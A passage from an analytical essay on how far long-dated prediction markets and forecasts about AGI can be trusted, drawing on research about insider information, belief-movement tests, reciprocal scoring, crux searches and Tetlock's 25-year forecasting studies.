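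If insiders make prices more accurate, the two groups should be about equally accurate at 90 days, after adjusting for question difficulty, and the first group should become more accurate than the second near the end. Suppose both groups score 0.20 at 90 days, and on the last day the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.12. Insiders could then account for up to 0.08 of the first group's improvement, though some of that might come from public hints, since companies advertise their launches. Either way, the 90-day score of 0.20 is the better starting point for using this record to judge AGI prices.

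It's important to count back from the deadline rather than the event, because a contract on a release by December settles early if the release happens in October. Nobody could have picked the date "seven days before it settled" in advance.

Le's finding that calibration worsens more than a month before closing is close to the first half of this test. But Le's categories don't separate out AI questions or questions that insiders could answer. The Polymarket trade times in Le's data are also uncertain by about three hours, which would blur a burst of insider trading just before an announcement.

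### What remains without insiders

Markets can be accurate about things nobody knows in advance. Crane and Strumpf scored each day's prices in the 2024 US presidential race, and Kalshi's were more accurate than both poll-based models in every state they compared. A campaign's private polls might have given traders an edge, but could not have told them the result. The states' results were correlated, so Kalshi's record is weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes would be. Still, insiders don't account for all of the markets' accuracy.

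Another reply is that tournament forecasters also have a record on AI questions, and they mostly work from public information. Inside information may still have a small effect on that record, since a forecaster on Metaculus can look up a market price that an insider has just moved.

Laboratory staff also know things about the more distant future, such as chip orders, plans for data centres and early research results, and this knowledge could improve a price for 2029. But they can know that a company plans to train a much larger model in 2028 without knowing what the model will be able to do. Macey and Enriques similarly distinguish information that changes the odds from information that reveals the outcome.

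Employees also have less reason to trade on information that only changes the odds than on information that settles the outcome. An employee who knows of a launch the night before and buys YES at 30 cents more than triples her money. Suppose instead that an OpenAI employee in April 2026 thought an announcement of AGI before 2030 was 55% likely, when Kalshi's price was 44%. Buying YES would return about 6% a year on average, plus 3.25% interest, but she would have a 45% chance of losing her stake and might also lose her job.

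The real-money AGI contracts differ from a question about AGI in 2035 because they pay out on a company's announcement. Some employees will probably know about that announcement days or weeks ahead, and some could influence the outcome. Macey and Enriques call contracts with this weakness "corruption-prone". An executive who held YES, for example, would have a reason to use the word "AGI" in a speech. A contract's price might begin as a long-range forecast but would then come to reflect inside information. If Kalshi's price rose to 95 cents the day before an announcement in 2029, its final score would be excellent, but that would be no evidence that 44 cents had been a good estimate in 2026.

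## The lack of feedback on long-dated contracts, and substitutes for it

The fourth premise is that long-dated contracts give traders no feedback for years. This affects prices in two ways, because when a contract settles, forecasters learn where they went wrong and money moves from those who were wrong to those who were right.

### How settled contracts move money

Money moving between traders can correct a price even if none of them learns anything. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. Fay puts the probability at 70% and Gus puts it at 50%. They start with $100 each and trade only with each other. Both follow the Kelly rule, staking the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. As in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's main model, where traders bet the same way, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the two beliefs, or 60 cents.

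At that price, Fay spends $25 on YES and Gus spends $16.67 on NO. If the event happens, Fay has $116.67 and Gus has $83.33, so she has 1.4 times as much as he does. If it doesn't, she has $75 and he has $125, so she has 0.6 times as much. These multiples are the ratios of the probabilities they gave to what happened (0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5), and they apply to every later contract too, whatever its price. After n contracts, of which k end in YES,

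Fay's wealth / Gus's wealth = 1.4^k × 0.6^(n − k)

After 50 contracts have settled, with the typical 35 YES results, the ratio is about 61 to 1. The price has risen to 69.7 cents, which is almost exactly right, although neither trader has changed their mind. If none of the contracts has settled, the ratio is still 1 to 1 and the price is still 60 cents.

This process is slow when errors are small. If the events happen 10% of the time and the two traders believe 10% and 5%, the typical ratio after 50 contracts is only 2.8 to 1, and reaching 61 to 1 takes about 200 contracts. Even in the original example, luck puts Gus ahead after 50 contracts about 8% of the time, and it would do so more often if the contracts shared a cause, as AI contracts from the same year do. Traders can use money from short-dated contracts to trade long-dated ones, but they earned it by being right about different questions.

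### Habits that pay at one year

Learning also takes many resolved questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Someone who answers 100 ten-year questions in 2026 has to wait until 2036 to get the results and use them in a second attempt.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere starts from this lack of "predict/check/improve cycles". More worryingly, he claims that forecasters may learn from the cycles they do get, on short-range questions, to expect little change, and that this habit misleads them on long-range questions.

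The hazard formula shows how feedback on one-year questions could improve a forecaster's answers to them while making her ten-year forecasts worse. Suppose the true annual hazard is 10%, and Hana begins by guessing 25%. After some disappointing results, she learns to expect little change and lowers her guess to 2%. Her penalty, the squared gap between her probability and the true one, falls from 0.0225 to 0.0064 on one-year questions. Over ten years, her old guess compounds to 94% and her new one to 18%, while the true probability is 65%, so her ten-year penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

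Sempere adds that forecasters may have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, much as startups adapted to low interest rates. He also points out that forecasters with good short-range records can hold different long-range views. His forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its tournament.

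Some evidence suggests that forecasts of little change are no longer accurate even over short periods, at least for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is one writer's review, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. In the XPT, however, "no change" forecasts did well.

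If Todd is right, feedback on AI questions now discourages the habit that Sempere worried about, which should help forecasts of 2027. The problem remains for 2035, because forecasters might learn to expect fast change and keep expecting it after progress slows. The more capable language models in Merrill and colleagues' measles test made that mistake.

Forecasters could try to get long-range feedback from the past. Sempere mentions an app for "past-casting", in which people forecast questions that have already resolved, but calls such shortcuts imperfect. A ten-year version would require forecasters in 2026 to say what they would have expected in 2016, but anyone who knows enough about AI to make a sensible forecast also knows how the decade turned out.

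### Selling before settlement

A trader can find out whether a bet on a long-dated contract made money by selling before it settles. If she buys YES on AGI before 2030 at 44 cents and sells a year later at 60, she has made 16 cents. People who sell at a profit can bet more next time, so resale moves money between traders much as settlement does. It also removes much of the cost of waiting.

Her profit shows that she predicted the price. This is the same as predicting AGI only if the price moved closer to the truth. Suppose she believes the chance is 30%, but expects excitement about the next OpenAI model to lift the price to 60 cents. Buying at 44 cents is a good bet for her, even though she thinks YES is already overpriced. If enough people trade like this, the profits go to those who are best at guessing other traders' opinions.

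John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a beauty contest won by whoever picks the faces that other entrants will pick. The YES buyers in the contract on the Second Coming may have been doing something similar, since their best hope was that other traders would soon need cash.

Settlement does limit how far the price can stray. Whoever holds YES at settlement receives a dollar or nothing, so traders near the deadline have to think about AGI itself. Earlier traders should anticipate this, and so should the traders before them. With a month left, a contract may pass through only a few more owners, but with ten years left it may pass through dozens, many of whom plan to sell long before settlement.

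Resale is also expensive in small contracts. If the gap between buying and selling prices were as wide as on Polymarket's Anthropic contract, the price would have to rise by almost six cents before a buyer broke even, so she couldn't profit by reselling if she had spotted a smaller error.

### Testing how prices move

The way a forecast changes can show that something is wrong with it even before the question resolves. If a forecaster expects to say 60% next month, she should say 60% now. A good forecast therefore shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, and it shouldn't move a lot without getting closer to 0% or 100%.

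Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the second idea into a test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the average movement over any period must equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

Their example is the question of whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

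For a contract at 44 cents, the squared price changes up to settlement, measured in dollars, should add up to about 0.25 on average (0.44 × 0.56). A price that keeps swinging between 30 and 60 cents soon exceeds that, because each swing adds 0.09 (0.30²). This would suggest traders are overreacting to news, and it can be detected before anyone knows whether AGI will arrive.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others, so a forecaster could use the test to learn whether she tends to move too much. Prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved by about the right amount after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid changes.

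Long-dated prices might do worse than sports prices because of the kind of news they depend on. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news about whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s is weak evidence, such as a new benchmark score or an executive's remark. A trader could profit by betting that the price will reverse after such news. Her profits would be a sign of skill in judging how much the news matters, but the price could still be at the wrong level.

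The test also has little power when applied to a single contract. For a price that starts at 50 cents, Augenblick and Rabin prove that movement above 2.69 is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence. That takes 30 swings of 30 cents. Their simulations suggest the true threshold is nearer 1.31, which still takes 15 such swings. One contract can't establish that a price moved too little, so an AGI price that hardly changes because nobody is trading can't fail the test.

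The test is worst at detecting an error that all the traders share. Suppose they believe the annual hazard of AGI is 10% when it is really 5%. A ten-year contract then costs 65 cents when it should cost 40. If AGI doesn't arrive in the first year, they lower the price to 61 cents, as they should given their beliefs. The price falls by only 2 cents on average that year, because the 5% chance of a jump to a dollar offsets part of the decline. So a price can be 25 cents too high and still look almost perfectly rational for years.

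### The moving date for weakly general AI

The best-known moving forecast of this kind comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). "Weakly general" requires less than most definitions of AGI. People usually quote the median, the date by which forecasters give a 50% chance of such a system. The number of forecasters only grows, so saved copies of the page can be ordered by it.

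| Copy of the question | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1,516 forecasters | December 2025 | November 2027 | June 2032 |
| Metaculus, 1,581 forecasters | September 2025 | October 2026 | May 2029 |
| Metaculus, 1,663 forecasters | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 |
| Metaculus, 1,674 forecasters (31 August 2025) | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 |
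| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters (26 July 2026) | not shown | August 2028 | not shown |

Between the last two copies, the median moved 16 months later in 11 months. A median date should move later whenever time passes and the event hasn't happened, just as the price of a release contract should fall each week without a release. The shift is therefore not enough to conclude that the forecasters were too optimistic in 2025 and are now correcting themselves.

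We can estimate how big this effect should have been. In August 2025, the forecasters gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. If the probability between those dates is spread evenly, about 36% of the total was on dates that had passed by 26 July 2026. Half of the remaining 64% is 32%, so the new median should be the date when the old forecast reached 68% (36% + 32%). If the probability between 50% and 75% is also spread evenly, that date is in mid-2029.

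The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that. So the forecasters may have received news that made them expect weakly general AI sooner, even though the headline date moved from 2027 to 2028. The estimate is rough, since spreading the probability differently would move the expected median to spring 2029. Over a hundred new forecasters had also joined, and some of the others may not have updated old forecasts with early dates. But the later headline date is clearly poor evidence that the earlier forecast was too optimistic.

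More generally, Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't tell whether a sequence of expected values is suspicious without knowing how widely the forecaster thinks the outcome could vary. A 16-month jump that would be huge for someone certain of the date to within a year would be small for someone whose estimates range from next year to 2060.

The chance of the event by a fixed date doesn't have this problem. In August 2025, the forecasters' chance of weakly general AI by 23 August 2028 was about 61%, again assuming an even spread, and by July 2026 it was 50%. Squaring the change gives a movement of 0.012. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their statistical test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, so this one change is almost no evidence of whether the forecasters are rational. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after the last of these copies, and the median may have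 moved again.

### Paying people to predict each other

An organiser can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't yet known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends this for long-range risks, where feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. In reciprocal scoring, the method it favours, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the organiser pays more for closer predictions. The organiser can pay within days, even if the question is about the next century.

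*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and report what they find, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If the prize depends only on agreement, all three could agree on zero and collect it. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too to match that person's answer.

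Karger and colleagues acknowledge several other ways reciprocal scoring could fail. People might adjust their answers for a bias they expect in the other team, cheat by coordinating with a friend, or ignore evidence that the other team may not have. On the last point, they reply that large teams find most of the evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

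Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group received prizes by lottery, regardless of their answers. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored the full range of values that people thought possible, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery group.

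So people can make good forecasts while trying to match a panel. But these panelists had proven skill on short-range questions, which were the kind being asked. Matching such a panel is a sensible way to forecast next month's oil price. Nobody has a comparable record on AGI, so it's much less clear that matching any panel would work there.

A second study shows that comparing forecasters with one another can fail to reveal an error they share. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters to estimate how many COVID-19 deaths various US policies would prevent. The teams largely agreed on which policies would prevent the most deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for total US COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the number reported was just under 379,000.

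This is only one outcome, and it was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so it shouldn't count as a disastrous miss. The scoring matters more, because if the other team's median was also close to 280,000, someone who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than someone who repeated the consensus. In a reciprocal contest on AGI, both teams might make the same mistake about how fast AI develops, and the payments would encourage them to keep making it.

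Seven of the 19 people who completed a survey after the second study admitted that they sometimes hadn't reported their true beliefs, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

Sempere suggests asking what a group will forecast a year from now, but this has a similar weakness. The question resolves in a year, but on the group's opinion, so forecasters aren't penalized for a mistake that the group still makes when the year ends.

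### Settling a market on its last forecast

The simplest way to build a market on the same principle is to let people trade as usual and then settle the contracts at the final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market would be a bubble, because the contracts would have no value apart from what other people will pay for them. The paper discusses a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market's forecasts were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so their accuracy is no evidence for a market that traders know will settle at the final price.

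Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and enters a new one.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee.
4. Everyone earlier gets paid for moving the forecast towards the final one, and loses for moving it away.

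If the previous forecast was p, yours is q and the final one is r, your payment is proportional to

r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising the forecast from 40% to 50% earns you about 0.06 units if the final forecast is 60% and loses you about 0.04 if it is 35%.

The last forecaster's forecast is used in place of the real outcome because she has seen everyone else's forecast as well as her own evidence. If you believe the probability is 50%, and later forecasters will combine your evidence with theirs, you should expect the final forecast to average 50%. You might still want to exaggerate, to push the last forecaster towards certainty, because agreeing on a near-certain forecast pays more than agreeing on an uncertain one. Paying the last few people a flat fee prevents this, because enough independent evidence always arrives between you and the person who determines your payment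 to outweigh the exaggeration.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning no one gains by lying if the others are honest. People could also coordinate on repeating the same number, but they would all earn nothing because nobody would be improving on the previous forecast. If this worked for AGI, traders would get paid within weeks and wouldn't have to lock up capital for a decade.

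The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, have the same prior beliefs and have evidence that is independent once we know the outcome. All three assumptions seem doubtful for AGI. People disagree sharply about it before they see any evidence, and much of their evidence comes from the same few charts and announcements.

Shared evidence could mislead such a market. Suppose the forecast starts at 30%, and a chart of recent progress is 1.5 times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by the deadline as if it won't. The chart should raise the forecast to 39%. If ten people have seen the same chart and each treats the others' forecasts as new evidence, they will raise it to 96%. The final forecaster will agree with them, and all ten will make a profit.

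A common prior can also be wrong. If everyone starts at 80% when 30% would be sensible, the payments won't bring the forecast down. Srinivasan and colleagues present only theory and call for experiments, noting that tests of related methods have had mixed results.

### Near-term questions that divide long-term views

The remaining substitute uses real outcomes that arrive early. If optimists and pessimists about 2100 expect different things by 2030, the results in 2030 should show which group to trust. Forecasters call a short-term question that divides the two groups in this way a crux.

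*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most thorough search for cruxes, a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

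One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried person and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5%.

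An example in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a crux a 20% chance of resolving YES. If it does, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, she lowers it to 0.4%. The question is useful to her because a YES more than triples her estimate, but either answer leaves her far below someone at 20%.

Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, also have to average to the 1% she believes now, because she can't expect the evidence to persuade her in a particular direction. A good forecast shouldn't drift for the same reason. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that large disagreements probably never have a single decisive crux, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

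Their findings about weak cruxes may matter more for AI markets. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities accounted for little of the two groups' long-term disagreement. Many short-dated AI questions cover these subjects, so someone could answer hundreds of them correctly without helping to settle which group is right about 2100. The worried group's strongest cruxes tended to concern AI safety research, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and power-seeking AI.

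The project may understate how useful cruxes could be for AGI contracts, because it asked about catastrophe and the two groups largely agreed about powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. Trends over the next few years might divide people more clearly on whether AGI arrives by 2035. The estimates also depend on 22 people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and they may change them more or less than they expect.

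AI forecasters might make it easier to search for better cruxes, since they could estimate how thousands of near-term results would change a long-term forecast. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which a search for cruxes relies on. This is also a small example of accuracy failing to carry over from one type of question to another.

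Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show whose forecasts were better over seven years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should change anyone's mind about 2100.

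## How forecasting accuracy changes with distance in time

A few people recorded long-range probability forecasts decades ago, and enough time has passed to score them. In the best-known project, Expert Political Judgment, Philip Tetlock (who later co-led the Good Judgment Project) gathered forecasts from specialists in world affairs in the late twentieth century. A typical question asked whether the majority party in a stable democracy would lose, keep or strengthen its majority over the next two elections. Each specialist forecast events in two countries inside their field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare the same people as experts and as outsiders.

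### What the project found at one to five years

People often cite Tetlock's 2005 book on the project as proof that forecasts beyond five years are worthless, or that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The first claim comes partly from Tetlock himself, who wrote in a later book, *Superforecasting*, that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out".

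Luke Muehlhauser looked up the scores behind that sentence for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Here are the scores, converted with Tetlock's own guide to reading them:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
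| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

A forecaster who couldn't tell events apart would score 0% in the last column. At the longer horizon, the experts moved towards chance, but only from 16% to 13%, and the non-experts' calibration improved slightly.

In the book, experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, government policy and the economy. But the book couldn't show that ten-year forecasts fail, because only a few had come due by 2005, and none of the 25-year forecasts had.

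Data from the Good Judgment Project also suggest that how quickly accuracy declines depends on who is forecasting. A chart from the project's unpublished final-year report, reproduced by Open Philanthropy, shows that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at predicting which way it would resolve. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and roughly as good as they were at 125 days. This is consistent with their accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, though a year of data can't establish that.

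### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock had also asked small groups for forecasts 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All of them estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back this with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

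Fifteen of the 47 people counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. To qualify in 1988, they only had to say that a good portion of their career had involved the subject, while in 1997 they also had to have written about it. Nine people in the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Always answering the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
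|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is a demanding comparison because it uses the actual frequency of events, which nobody knew in advance. Proliferation experts clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years. They averaged 0.034 across all three horizons, against 0.057 for non-experts. They didn't do this by predicting proliferation everywhere, since they were wrong only 23% of the time when they gave a country more than a 50% chance, compared with 45% for non-experts.

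Border experts had no advantage at any horizon, and as the horizon lengthened, error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Border forecasters lost more of their skill, so the difference isn't only due to how often the events happened. A Brier score tends to worsen as events become less rare, but the base-rate score worsened by about 0.08 in both subjects between 5 and 25 years. Over the same period, the proliferation experts' score worsened by only 0.03, while the border forecasters' worsened by 0.09.

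A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate leads to the same conclusion. It is how often forecasts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that proliferation experts went from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-experts fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

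This supports a limited kind of transfer. Proliferation experts were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while border experts had no lead to begin with. Calibration also held up fairly well. The average proliferation forecast was 2 points too high at five years, about right at ten and 6 points too high at 25. The average border forecast was between 1 and 3 points too low throughout.

An optimistic interpretation for AI forecasts is that people who are more accurate than others on a subject in the short term will probably remain so over longer periods. However, the nuclear questions differed only in their deadlines, while AGI contracts also differ in subject from short-term AI questions.

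### How much evidence three countries provide

The study is weaker evidence than it looks, because only ten of its 126 outcomes were positive and those ten came from three countries. The 126 outcomes come from 42 nuclear questions (21 in each year), each with three horizons. Pakistan accounts for five of the positive outcomes, North Korea for three and India for two. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, so one episode produced seven of the ten. In a significance test, the probability of so large an expert advantage arising by luck is below one in a thousand, but the test treats all 126 outcomes as independent.

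The experts did at least identify the right countries. According to the figures in the reply, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. Experts also gave lower probabilities than non-experts to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Taiwan (1% against 7%). Iran was an exception, since experts gave it 52% and non-experts 46%.

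Because Iran came close to acquiring nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the results as if it had succeeded, and the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they also counted Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Libya as having acquired weapons, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. These checks can't replace independent cases, but they make it less likely that the experts' whole lead came from one lucky result.

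Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps with nuclear weapons and not with borders because of how regular their causes are. Expertise is useful when a process is regular enough for experts to predict but not so regular that everyone can. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, its leaders need a reason to want one, and sanctions or a military attack may stop them. Borders change for too many different local reasons for one person to know them all.

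Another commentator, Etel Solingen, thinks the non-experts relied on too simple a theory, in which any threatened country able to build a bomb eventually does. Tetlock and colleagues find some support for this in the forecasts, because non-experts gave higher probabilities to most of the countries that fit the theory and lower ones to the countries that tested weapons.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and helped most at 25 years. A more complicated method that tries to combine people's private knowledge did slightly better than a simple average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25, perhaps because most of the disagreement at that horizon was noise. This is mildly encouraging for long-dated prices and platform forecasts, which also combine many opinions, as long as the forecasters don't share the same errors.

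### Probabilities that rise too slowly

On average, the forecasters raised their probabilities by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years, and by another 8 points between 10 and 25. To check whether these increases were large enough, Tetlock and colleagues used each five-year forecast to calculate what the 10- and 25-year forecasts should be if the risk stayed constant. For example, someone who says 20% for 5 years should say 36% for 10 and 67% for 25.

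Most people who started at 10% or more raised their probabilities by less than the formula implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they stayed too close to their first answer. Proliferation experts came nearest to the formula, so in this study the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. The formula isn't useful for the 65% of forecasts that were zero, since a zero risk compounds to zero. Many of those zeros probably stood for small positive numbers, because the scale went up in steps of ten points and forecasters were told to round anything below 5% down to zero.

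Another explanation is that the risk of some events falls over time, though Tetlock and colleagues doubt this was true of borders between 1997 and 2022. A third explanation, which matters for AGI, is that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should raise her probabilities more slowly than the formula implies, even if she thinks the true risk is constant.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a country has no chance of getting nuclear weapons and that it has a 40% chance in every five-year period. Her five-year forecast is 20%. Over 25 years, the 40% risk compounds to 92%, so her forecast is half of that, or 46%. Compounding her 20% forecast over the same period would give 67%, which is too high given her beliefs. Similarly, someone who thinks that current methods will either produce AGI fairly soon or not at all should have a probability that rises quickly for a few years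 and then flattens. We therefore can't call a long-dated AGI forecast too low just because it is lower than the result of compounding next year's probability.

Raising probabilities too slowly as the time horizon lengthened did not always make the forecasts too low. The 25-year proliferation forecasts were still slightly too high on average, partly because the five-year forecasts were already too high. These two errors can offset each other, so a forecaster who makes both can look well calibrated at long range without having reasoned well.

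### Nuclear war in 50 and 100 years

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The answers for 2047 and 2097 can't be scored yet, but they are rare evidence of what a group with a better short-range record believed about the distant future.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
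| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts gave lower probabilities of war for the first two periods, and no war happened, so they scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years. Knowing which group has been more accurate so far therefore helps very little in choosing a probability for 2097.

The averages also imply a chance of war between 2022 and 2047 if there was none by 2022. For the experts, it is about 20%, nearly double the chance they gave for the first 25 years. For the non-experts, it is about 15%, slightly less than they gave for the first 25. The experts therefore thought war was less likely than the non-experts did in the first period, which is the one we can check, but more likely in the second.

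The experts' better score also depends on a single event, a war, not happening before 2007. If it had, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73). The true risk may have been tiny, or it may have been 5% a year and the world was lucky. Similarly, a forecaster who has correctly said "no AGI yet" every year may have estimated the probability well or may have been lucky.

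### Is AGI a slow-moving variable?

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their scale was coarse, and people spent only about a minute on each country. Most importantly, they chose questions that long-range forecasters had some chance of getting right. They say that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They counted a subject as slow-moving only if it changed in more than 5% but fewer than 25% of cases over 25 years.

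AGI doesn't fit that description very well. Kalshi's traders put the chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 at 44%, far above 25% in under four years. They may be wrong, and AGI may turn out to be slow, but a forecaster can't rely on that without already knowing the answer.

The proliferation experts also had precedents. By 1997 nuclear weapons had existed for half a century, several countries had built them, and everyone knew roughly what building them required. The experts were forecasting which country would be next. Forecasting AGI is more like asking physicists in the early 1930s, before anyone had discovered fission, when someone would build the first atomic bomb. Tetlock's study contains no question of that type.

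Much of the experts' success also came from distinguishing countries where the event was likely from those where it was unlikely. AGI is a single event, so forecasters have no cases to sort and need to get the level of the probability right.

If AGI follows predictably from steady trends such as the falling cost of computing, expertise in AI could help with long-range forecasts, as expertise in proliferation does. Treisman gives an example from his own research in which the long run is easier to forecast than the short run. Economic development eventually makes countries more democratic, but it's hard to say when. Perhaps AGI by 2100 is easier to forecast than AGI by 2030 for the same reason. But such a forecast requires knowing how much computing power AGI takes and what else it needs, and people disagree about that.

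Extending the study's results much beyond 25 years would also be a mistake. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and projected that border forecasters would be no better than a coin flip after a little over 50 years, while proliferation experts would still beat one after 100. But the curves were fitted to only three horizons, and beating a coin flip is easy when most of the events are rare.

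### Why older forecasts rarely help

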